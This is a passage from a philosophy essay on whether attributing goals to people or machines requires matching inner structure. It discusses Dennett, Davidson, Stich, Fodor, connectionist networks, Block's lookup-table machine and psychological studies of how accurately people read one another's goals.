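| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

In frame F the rule doesn't shorten the description, so by Dennett's test the bar code pattern isn't there, even though the frame came from the same program as the others. In frame E the rule saves fewer than 80 bits, and stating the rule uses up some of those. But Dennett treats each frame as a small sample of a much larger body of data. With more data the saving grows, while the rule takes the same number of bits to state.

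A more elaborate example comes from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. This rule determines everything that happens, and nothing is hidden from view. Someone could in principle arrange an enormous number of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict roughly what would come next by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program might play badly or stray cells might damage the machine, but it would take vastly less calculation.

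### Two bettors and too many patterns

Dennett accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones relies on the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a more complicated pattern that also predicts most of what Jones regards as noise, and expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. If each bets a pound at even odds, Jones gains 34 pence per bet on average and Brown gains 90. But Brown's calculations are slow, and if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones gets richer, even though Brown may say that his own pattern is more real.

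The bookkeeper's behaviour may contain patterns of both kinds. An observer who thinks only that she wants the debt between Ben and Carl settled will be right about most of what she does and, like Jones, can treat the rest as noise. But the rest includes who has to pay. Both readings pick out real patterns by the compression test, so we can't use the test to choose between them. Dennett says the choice depends on things like how quickly we can spot the simpler pattern and how dangerous errors are.

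Some critics think this makes it too easy for a pattern to count as real. The philosopher James McAllister points out that empirical data contain many patterns, and asks how we could tell which of them are evidence of something in the world. Frame D shows the problem, because "The first bar is black and the rest could be anything" also saves some bits, and so do many other partial descriptions.

The test still excludes a lot. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so any one system of description can shorten fewer than one frame in a thousand by more than ten bits. Giving each frame a short name doesn't avoid this limit, because a system that names every possible frame needs names about 900 bits long. Most data therefore contain no pattern worth mentioning, though data that contain one pattern usually contain many.

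Several philosophers have proposed stricter tests. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would attribute beliefs and desires only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This test seems to exclude the simple thermostat, since "it turns the boiler off at twenty degrees" covers everything it does. The test would admit the bookkeeper, whose letters, telephone calls and searches have little in common apart from their aim. Tyler Millhouse, in an argument reposted by Geometry Matters, suggests that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation needed to find it.

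Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that the simplest model that predicts a process as well as possible is essentially unique, a result that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions in connection with Dennett. But people who read goals accept less accurate predictions to save effort, as Jones does, and the theorem doesn't pick out one best way of doing that. I think the critics are right that compression alone can't decide which goal someone has, although Dennett never promised that it would. Bennett's test helps with the thermostat but not with Ben and Carl, since both readings of the bookkeeper unify her behaviour.

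### A pattern in behaviour and a pattern in the brain

Dennett thinks that people often confuse two empirical claims. The first is that behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He considers this "confirmed beyond skepticism". The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. This would be true if the bookkeeper's want had an inner counterpart with separate parts for Ben, for repaying and for Carl. We can doubt the second claim without doubting the first.

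In 1981 Dennett expected some version of the language of thought, loosely interpreted, to prove correct. He argued, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn do in their argument from productivity, that the machinery a system needs grows explosively as its abilities increase, and that human language is our only model of a system of representation compact and extensible enough to handle that growth. He called this a "what else could it be?" argument and warned that every detailed model so far had run into the same explosive growth.

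By 1991 Dennett was exploring an alternative, which he illustrated with more pictures of bars. In the original frames, an exact rule produced the bars, and noise then obscured them. Dennett thinks this is how Fodor pictures the mind. For the new pictures, his program scattered black dots most densely around five centres, so that the bars had no edges. It then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave every dot inside it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program contained no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. Dennett suggests that language sharpens thought in a similar way. Brain activity may be complicated and continuous, and it looks like a set of definite beliefs because people have to express it in separate words.

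Step 3 can mean two things. It may mean that having a readable goal does not consist in having systematic inner structure, which follows if interpretationism is right. Or it may mean that something without systematic inner structure could behave in all the ways that make the bookkeeper's goal readable. Interpretationism doesn't settle that, because it depends on what kinds of machinery can produce such behaviour.

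People's success at reading one another doesn't settle the question either. Dennett predicted in 1971 that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction assumes that they want to answer correctly and are able to, and it would hold for any Martians we could talk to. Because it assumes nothing about how they work out the answer, he concluded that its success can neither confirm nor disconfirm any account of their inner design. So a defender of step 3 can't use successful mindreading as evidence that human heads lack systematic structure, and Fodor can't use it alone as evidence that they have it.

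### Davidson's interpreter

The philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that we find beliefs and desires by interpreting what people do and say. He explained an action by pairing a belief with a desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. But we can't infer either one from the action without assuming something about the other. A man standing under a tree suggests a belief that it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. The bookkeeper's reminder to Ben was inconclusive for the same reason.

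Interpreting speech raises a similar difficulty. Davidson imagined a "radical interpreter", who has to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter seems to face a circle, because knowing what a sentence means requires knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady while working out meaning, by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent with one another. He called this the principle of charity, and thought interpretation couldn't begin without it.

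Suppose the speaker accepts one sentence when Ben hands Carl money, and another with the same words in a different order when Carl hands Ben money. By assuming that the speaker is right both times, the interpreter can work out which position in the sentence belongs to the payer. This relies on systematic structure. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes, Davidson required a theory of meaning to be compositional, so that it derives what a sentence means from its parts. But this structure belongs to the speaker's language and the interpreter's theory of it, and the speaker's thoughts may or may not have matching parts.

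More than one interpretation can satisfy the principle of charity and fit the same behaviour, and the philosopher Piers Rawling notes that there may be infinitely many. Davidson found this harmless. In his view, two good interpretations of the same person are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to record the same facts. Temperature is still real even though the same air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius.

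Some differences between interpretations are like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. One interpreter may report that the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl, and another that she wants Carl to get his money back from Ben. But Dennett thinks the analogy with temperature is flawed, because two interpretations could work equally well for many years and still lead to different predictions about a particular occasion, even one as serious as a suicide. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze. Dennett's view is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on an interpretation, since it implies that a long record of success need not show which of two conflicting predictions to believe.

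### Irrational people

Dennett and Davidson both start by assuming that the other person is largely rational. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people are often irrational and we still read them perfectly well. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. An astronaut may set the controls wrongly because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. A man allergic to chocolate may want a chocolate bar even though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. An ideally rational agent would do none of these things, so if beliefs and desires are what such an agent would have, we couldn't describe these people at all.

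Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" is that descriptions in terms of belief and desire fail when people are irrational. According to Dennett, if someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they missed some information or have different priorities. We give up on their rationality only in extreme cases, and then we switch to the design stance, as asylum staff might with a patient who does the opposite of whatever they suggest. The boy at the lemonade stand is a good counterexample, because our first thought is that he made a mistake in arithmetic.

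On the "soft line", we start from an ideal of rationality and correct it through experience. Dennett grants that everyone has learned a lot about how people go wrong, but insists that we add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality. He was uneasy about building a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. He compared such an allowance to a rule that a chess game is legal as long as it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one, and it seems closer to what people do.

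It raises a problem for step 3, however, which Dennett described in 1971. Suppose a creature reasons correctly from "if P then Q" about some subjects but not others, as people appear to do in Wason's card puzzles. We can still interpret it by giving it a separate rule for each subject. But each such gap makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we have to abandon the intentional stance. So even an interpretationist needs the agent's behaviour to be fairly systematic, whatever its inner states are like. People remain readable despite their gaps because they don't have too many, and because other people know roughly where the gaps are.

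Stich's own explanation of why familiar irrationality causes so little trouble is that we compare others with ourselves, not with an ideal. To attribute a belief to someone is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to express that belief. He illustrates the difference with two men who work at a factory. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to prevent an explosion because he didn't realise that his data implied a certain equation. No one had yet proved the theorem needed to show this, so we understand and excuse him. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees the light, but does nothing, and he explains that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We don't believe him, and we look for a hidden motive.

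If Stich is right, how well people can read an AI system depends on whether it fails in ways they recognise. A bookkeeping program that occasionally overlooked an entry would be like Oscar. One that could handle three debts or five but not four would be more like Otto, and we might suspect it of a motive it didn't have.

Stich also rejects Dennett's view that we can attribute beliefs without assuming anything about the brain. For Stich, a belief is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour, and when we attribute beliefs in everyday life, we assume that the brain is organised in a certain way. If it turned out not to be, there would be no beliefs or desires, however well we had been predicting one another's behaviour.

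## Whether real goals need matching inner structure

Jerry Fodor agreed with Stich that beliefs and desires are inner causes of behaviour, but he thought that our success in predicting one another is strong evidence that we have them. If he is right, step 3 fails. People may read goals without thinking about inner structure and still succeed only because the structure is there.

### Fodor's argument from success

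In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor imagines that a stranger phones him in New York from Arizona and invites him to lecture the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can predict from these few words where Fodor will be days later and thousands of miles away. If Fodor isn't at the airport, the airline is probably to blame. Fodor argues from examples like this roughly as follows.

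- A. People predict one another too well, and in too many situations, for it to be luck.
- B. They do so by relying on generalisations about what beliefs and desires cause. For example, someone who wants something, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, tends to take that action.
- C. The best explanation of this success is that the generalisations are largely true.
- D. So people have inner states with content that cause behaviour in the ways the generalisations describe.
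- E. The best explanation of how such states could work is that they are symbols, with parts that match the parts of the sentences we use to report them.

Claim D is what Fodor meant by vindicating common sense. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his three conditions: the states must be "semantically evaluable" (a belief can be true, and a desire can be satisfied), they must have causal powers, and everyday generalisations must be largely true of them. Fodor called this position Intentional Realism. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, called Fodor's defence of it vigorous, "even frantic".

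The generalisations in B have exceptions. A bookkeeper who wants Ben to repay Carl and believes that a letter would make him do so might still not write one if she has broken her wrist. Fodor replied that every science except basic physics has laws with exceptions. Geologists still say that a winding river wears away its outer bank, even though some rivers freeze.

Claim E is meant to explain why the bookkeeper's want leads her to do just what its content calls for, which is surprising because brain cells respond to chemicals and electrical signals, not to meanings. A computer shows how this could happen. It handles symbols by their form alone, but programmers can choose its rules so that what it does makes sense given what the symbols mean. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) explains that, on Fodor's view, an attitude has its effects through a syntactic structure that reflects its content.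 *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (2020) separates this view's claim that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to an inner symbol from its claim that the symbol has parts, as a sentence does.

One of Fodor's several arguments that intentions and wants have parts starts from complex behaviour. If an intention to raise your left hand normally makes you raise it, and an intention to hop on your right foot normally makes you hop, then when you do both at once, your intention probably contains those two as parts. This supports dividing a complex intention into simpler ones. Fodor also needed the argument from systematicity to divide the want that Ben repay Carl into Ben, repaying and Carl.

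So one can accept the argument as far as D and reject E. Dennett also disputes C, because he has another explanation of why we predict one another so well. He thinks evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to, so we can safely treat them as rational. But he calls this answer "strikingly uninformative", since it doesn't tell us how the machinery works. Fodor at least tries to explain the machinery, and I think this is the main advantage of his account. It would lose that advantage if someone described other machinery that could do the same job.

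### Beliefs that come one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if the brain's machinery were quite different from what talk of beliefs and desires suggests. They argued that connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, may lead to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist.

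In everyday explanation, people assume that beliefs and desires are separable from one another, that they have meanings, and that each can cause behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues began with these assumptions, which they called propositional modularity. For instance, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. Similarly, Alice may want to go to her office both to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. People assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there. It may have been only the wish to see her assistant, even if the e-mails would have been enough to bring her in on another day.

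The same goes for the bookkeeper. Suppose she wants Ben to repay Carl and also wants to clear her desk before a holiday. Either desire could lead her to write to Ben. A colleague who wonders which desire led her to write assumes that the two are separate and that one of them may have played no part.

To show what a memory without separable beliefs would be like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a tiny neural network, Network A, to classify sixteen statements. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They encoded each statement as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats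 have scales", which had not been in its training.

Network A holds all this information in 68 connection weights and a few other adjustable numbers. No group of these numbers separately stores "Dogs have fur". Every answer depends on many of them, and each also affects the answers to many other statements. In older models of memory, by contrast, each statement had its own node in a diagram, and a researcher could delete one without changing the others.

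Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's throughout the network, whereas if the extra fact had its own place, B should have been A with something added. A third network, trained on a few statements more or fewer, would differ from each as much as they differ from each other. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but a theorist describing their weights could find nothing they share that would explain it. Yet people ordinarily treat those who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions.

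Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if the best account of human memory is a network like this, nothing in the head is a belief that dogs have fur. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues thought the argument extends to desires, so it would also apply to goals. They did not claim that human memory works this way, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the conditional conclusion as one more reason to reject such networks.

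Human memory is probably not much like Network A, because Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Networks may also store facts separately in some way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence cleanly. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code of this kind in a network, though they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. The dispute is therefore partly experimental, since researchers can try to remove one fact from a network and see whether the others remain.

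One proposal was that the belief is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives the statement. Each statement does have its own pattern. But beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them, as your belief that kangaroos are marsupials probably has for years, and a network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

Ramsey and colleagues coded each statement with eight digits for the animal followed by eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have legs" begin with the same eight digits. The statements that go into Network A therefore have reusable parts, which is presumably how it got the cat's legs right, but the network doesn't have a separate place for each statement. A phrase book has separate entries, any of which an editor could delete, but it need not have reusable parts. Fodor's language of thought has both kinds of structure. The bookkeeper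 needs reusable parts to switch from chasing Ben to chasing Carl, and her wants need to be separable for there to be a fact about which of them made her write.

### Other levels and dispositions

Many philosophers reply that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for beliefs at the wrong level of description. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which exist even if a more basic science has no use for medium-sized objects. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, had already argued that a belief could be an event made up of many brain events, even if neuroscientists had no other reason to group them.

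Jones and colleagues consider a similar point about Fodor's demand that a "respectable science" should recognise beliefs. No such science recognises comfortable chairs, Picasso prints or legally binding sales, and nobody doubts that they exist. Fodor, they suggest, would treat beliefs differently because beliefs belong to a theory about causes, and the theory's explanations are false if no science recognises beliefs. That seems too strict. A sale can explain why someone handed over the keys to a house, even though physicists never mention sales. But the comparison with tables only assures us that wants exist at some higher level. To say that Alice went in to see her assistant and not to send e-mails, we also need to know what, at that level, makes one want active and the other idle.

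A mistaken theory may also describe things that exist. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no general rule for telling such cases from cases like phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, and called it a judgment call. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up much of what common sense tells us about belief and still say that beliefs exist. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard, one could also say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich later withdrew his support for the eliminativist inference from a mistaken theory of belief to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he argued that this inference depends on a theory of what words refer to, and that philosophers had no good way to choose one.

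Dispositional accounts avoid the problem in another way. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a belief or desire may consist in what someone would do. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), holds that to believe something is to have most of the dispositions to act, speak, feel and draw conclusions that we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will look there when they want one, will be surprised to find none, and will conclude that they needn't go to the shop.

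We can treat wanting similarly. If the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl, she will write to Ben, feel relieved when the money arrives, and take an interest when she hears that Ben has a new job. On this account, how her brain stores any of this makes no difference to whether she wants it. If she has only some of these dispositions, it may be neither quite true nor quite false that she wants Ben to repay Carl. People are often like this, so allowing for such cases seems a merit of the account.

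Ramsey and colleagues discussed a narrower proposal, that a belief is a network's standing tendency to produce a certain pattern of activity when it receives a certain statement. They objected that all of Network A's tendencies depend on the same weights, so nobody can say that one tendency was at work on a given occasion and another was not. The objection also has some force against Schwitzgebel. Alice would have gone to the office whichever of her desires was at work, so we can't use that fact to tell which one it was. A dispositionalist can look for other differences, such as what was on her mind as she drove in or whether she would have turned back on hearing that her assistant was ill. If there are none, the dispositionalist has to say there is no fact about which desire made her go.

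I don't find this very hard to accept, because people often can't say which of two good reasons moved them. It is also unclear how much everyday explanation involves a theory about causes. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues that our everyday understanding of one another is not a theory about mental states that cause actions. If Gall is right, people could discover that brains resemble Network A without having to give up anything they had believed about Alice.

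### Block's machine

If wants are dispositions, or patterns in behaviour, then anything that behaves in the right way should have them. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to be a counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was writing about intelligence, meaning having thought or reason at all, but the example works just as well for goals.

People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines that a large team writes down every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the conversations convincing, the team answers as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin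 with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

The team could fill the list with the answers a bookkeeper would give if she wanted Ben to repay Carl. We could ask the machine what it would do if Ben moved house, or if the ledger was wrong and Carl was the debtor, and it would always answer well. For an hour it would have complete behavioural systematicity. Yet it would contain only the list and a way of searching it, with no part that stands for Ben both when he pays and when he is paid. Block judges that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

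One explanation of this verdict is that we would really be reading the people who wrote the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his play isn't his own. But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come about by a cosmic accident, so in his view it is disqualified by how little processing it does. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees, and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, interpretationists could exclude the machine without looking inside. Typed conversation is indeed only part of behaviour, and a machine that only types can't check Ben's bank account. But Block extends the idea to a robot. He argues that eyes and ears can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so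 programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence of inputs.

A more common reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say. By my arithmetic, it would still have to store about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, since the other person says fifty of the hundred sentences.

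Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If having a mind means being able to behave in certain ways, then one conceivable thing that behaves in those ways without having a mind refutes the definition. This is a good answer to someone who offers such a definition, but a less good one to someone who wants to know whether to trust behaviour as evidence, because that person will never encounter such a machine.

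Dennett put the reply from impossibility to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed amending the definition of intelligence so that a system counts as intelligent only if it produces sensible responses without an explosive growth in search. As Block points out, this is a condition on what happens inside the system. Anyone who accepts it therefore concedes that behaviour is not all that matters.

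Interpretationists could avoid the concession by keeping the definition and agreeing that the machine would have goals. They could add that this commits them to very little, since no such machine will ever exist. But they would still have to admit that anything that actually behaves like the bookkeeper uses far less storage than a list would need, so its machinery must be compact, which is a claim about inner structure.

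Block doubts that compactness is enough for a mind. He imagines a robot whose computer predicts a person's every response by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It uses the same equations however long the conversation lasts, so its search need not face a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks the robot arguably isn't intelligent, although he admits that he has only sketched the argument. Even if he is right, the robot doesn't help defend step 3, because its computer tracks everything in the person's brain, and any systematic structure there will also be in the calculation.

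### How Dennett brings structure back

Dennett's definition of a believer doesn't mention inner structure, but he thinks the definition puts "a severe constraint" on what a believer can be like inside. His example is a thermostat that he gradually improves. With each improvement, fewer interpretations of its inner states fit. Eventually only one fits for practical purposes, though Dennett insists that others always remain possible in principle.

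The constraint works in both directions. If someone attached the simple thermostat to a water tank, it would carry on as before. The improved one would detect the change, and its inner states would shift in response. Dennett says that such a system contains a representation of its surroundings, or at least has one implicit in its organisation. For him, though, we decide that a system has beliefs because the intentional stance works, meaning that we can predict the system by treating it as a believer. We then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations.

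What a system's thoughts are about depends partly on its surroundings, even if it has a rich inner organisation. The thermostat's states concern one particular boiler because it is attached to that boiler. Fodor accepted something similar about people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined a distant planet just like Earth, with a duplicate of each of us. The duplicate bookkeeper's brain would match our bookkeeper's exactly, but she would want the duplicate Ben to pay, since she has never dealt with ours. So inner structure, however much like a sentence, can at most settle whether Ben is to pay or be paid, and not which Ben someone has in mind.

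Dennett expects something like a language of thought because of the same combinatorial explosion that rules out Block's machine. He observes that giving a system 10 per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, tends to make its insides many times more complicated. If the bookkeeper has 100 clients, for example, there are 9,900 ways for one of them to owe another money, about 49 million ways to choose two such debts, and about 162 billion ways to choose three. A bookkeeper with a separate inner state for each combination would soon run out of brain capacity, but one who could combine 100 names would manage easily.

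This is a strong argument against storing every combination separately, but it gives weaker support to the idea of sentences in the head. Dennett denies that a language of thought is inevitable. Network A is compact in that it uses the same weights for every statement, and it gives correct answers about some statements that were not in its training data. Nobody has shown that such a simple network could distinguish three debts, but Network A does show that a system can reuse its resources without storing separate sentences.

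The positions therefore ask for quite different things.

| Position | What a real want requires inside | Would Block's machine have wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | A separate state for each want, with parts like those of a sentence | No |
| Common sense, according to Ramsey and colleagues | A separate, meaningful state for each want, with or without parts | No |
| Block | Richer processing than searching a list, though not of any one kind | No |
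| Schwitzgebel | No particular structure, if the dispositions to act, feel and reason are there | Not if it has no feelings |
| Dennett | Whatever the behaviour takes, which in practice means compact machinery | Yes by his 1981 definition, no by the test he proposed to Block |

Step 3 is false if Fodor is right. If Dennett or Schwitzgebel is right, it is true as a claim about what a goal is, but anything that behaves as flexibly as the bookkeeper will still need machinery that it can reuse. That machinery may or may not let it reuse what it knows about Ben when he changes roles. A bookkeeper with one symbol for Ben as payer and an unrelated one for Ben as payee would need only 200 symbols for her 100 clients instead of 100. If she could also link each payer to the right payee, the number of symbols would not explode. But she might know how to collect money from Ben and not know where to send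 it when someone repaid him.

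## How accurately people read one another's goals

Fodor and Dennett disagreed about why people predict one another so well, but both relied on well-chosen examples to show that they do. Psychologists have tried to measure how accurately people do this, and their results bear on step 1, the claim that people reliably read one another's goals. Accuracy ranges from about 90 per cent to barely better than chance, depending on what people have to read and what information they have.

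"Reading a goal" covers several different tasks. A colleague who sees the bookkeeper look up Ben's number may work out the aim of that action, which is to call him. The colleague may also try to predict the bookkeeper's next choice, such as whether to write if Ben doesn't answer, or guess a passing thought, such as annoyance at Ben's excuses. Or the colleague may try to work out a lasting priority, such as whether the bookkeeper cares more about getting Carl his money or keeping Ben as a client.

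People readily attribute goals, even to things that have none, so their readiness is not evidence of accuracy. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and nearly all the viewers described characters who chased, fought or escaped from one another.

### The aims of visible actions

People are good at identifying what someone is trying to do. In *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System*, 24 people inferred the intentions behind actions with 91 per cent accuracy when the actor was their partner, 89 per cent when it was a stranger and 90 per cent when it was themselves. They were about as accurate with strangers as with themselves, so their errors probably had more to do with how little some actions reveal than with not knowing the person. Accuracy also depends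 on how many goals are plausible, and there are often more in everyday life than in an experiment.

Nicholas Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, recounts a story from an American officer who served in Afghanistan. The officer's unit gave civilians a telephone number to call when they saw Taliban fighters, and spent about $2 million on billboards and banners, but few people called. The Americans assumed that the civilians didn't know the number or didn't want to inform on anyone. When they finally asked, they learned that many people had tried to call but couldn't get through, because the Taliban shut down the telephone towers before coming into town at night. The Americans had mistaken inability for a lack of desire, which is easy to do when the only evidence is that someone didn't act.

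### Passing thoughts

The psychologist William Ickes developed a test of how well people read each other's passing thoughts and feelings. He films two people talking. Afterwards each of them watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. They then watch it again and, at each point where the other person reported something, guess what it was. Judges compare each guess with the report. In a common version of the scoring, they give two points for essentially the same content, one for similar content, and none for different content.

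A person's empathic accuracy is the percentage of the available points that they earn. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) prefers a more neutral name, because people can use the skill to help or to harm. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to take an opponent's money.

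Ickes told the interviewer Adrian Bye that strangers average about 20 per cent and close friends about 30, and that married couples do about as well as friends or slightly better. Someone who relies only on stereotypes and the general theme of the conversation scores about 5 per cent. Hardly anyone scores above 60. A score of 20 per cent could mean that one guess in five is right, or that two in five are roughly right and the rest are wrong.

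Some later scores are no higher. Men in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* averaged about 20 per cent accuracy in inferring their partners' thoughts. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) showed 326 White American students interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East, and the students averaged 9 per cent. Almost no one could have guessed some of the men's thoughts. When one man said he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself".

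The students did better when their guesses stayed close to what the man was saying aloud. This helped even when his thoughts differed from his words, though it helped less. Hodges and Kezer also describe a 2007 experiment by Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as those who also saw it. People who had only the pictures did much worse than both groups, and worse even than people who read a transcript. Reading faces seems to be largely a separate skill from guessing thoughts. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* reports that people's scores for recognising emotions were a poor guide to how well they guessed thoughts.

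These results are evidence against the view that people can generally tell what someone else is thinking. They are weaker evidence against step 1, because most passing thoughts are not goals. The bookkeeper may be thinking about lunch as she writes to Ben. A colleague who guesses that she is thinking about the debt would score nothing for that moment, but would still be right about why she is writing.

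### What couples and friends know

Opinions and preferences usually last longer than passing thoughts, so they are more like goals. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked one member of each of 104 couples to predict how much the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some guessers could use any method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, imagining it from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

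| What the guesser did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the guesser expected | Average error in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 1.15 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 1.21 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

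Epley points out in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* that random guessing would have produced about 2.9 exact matches. After ten years together, people who relied on what they already knew got only two more right than that. Counting exact matches understates their accuracy, though. Even people who had just heard their partner's views on every statement matched fewer than half of the ratings, because they had to turn a conversation into a number. Average error is a fairer measure, and people who could use any method were off by about a point and a half. Their predictions correlated 0.5 with the real answers (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). They had useful knowledge of their partners, but much less than they thought.

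Every group also expected far more matches than it achieved, and the people who felt surest did not do reliably better than the others. This may be the most worrying result for step 1, because people who read others correctly only some of the time can still be careful if they know when they are guessing, and these people mostly did not know.

Imagining the partner's point of view made the average error larger. Accuracy was also lower on two other measures, though those differences could have been due to chance. Across 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that imagining another person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy, although about two thirds of people in a separate survey had predicted that it would. Imagining the other person's perspective made people rely less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Couples often agree, and in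 one earlier study married people would have made better predictions by assuming that their spouse shared their views.

People who asked for their partner's opinions on half of the statements improved only on that half, because the researchers had chosen statements that had little to do with one another. A person's goals are usually more closely related. Anyone who learns that the bookkeeper wants Ben to repay Carl can work out that she will want to know Ben's new address.

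A later study with friends, *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), produced similar figures. People told to ask a friend about 21 statements were off by 0.86 points on average, compared with 1.35 for people who had no chance to ask. Other participants had five minutes alone with their friend and could ask whatever they liked. Thirty per cent asked about none of the statements, and only one in eight asked about all of them. One participant said that asking every question would be "a little bit stupid". People who were more confident beforehand tended to ask less, although they were no more accurate.

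Asking does not always help. In another experiment from the same study, people predicted how happy someone else would be with various divisions of money, and the 12 who asked did no better than the 34 who didn't. The group that asked was small, but asking was also less necessary, because most people like to get more money and participants could make good predictions from their own feelings.

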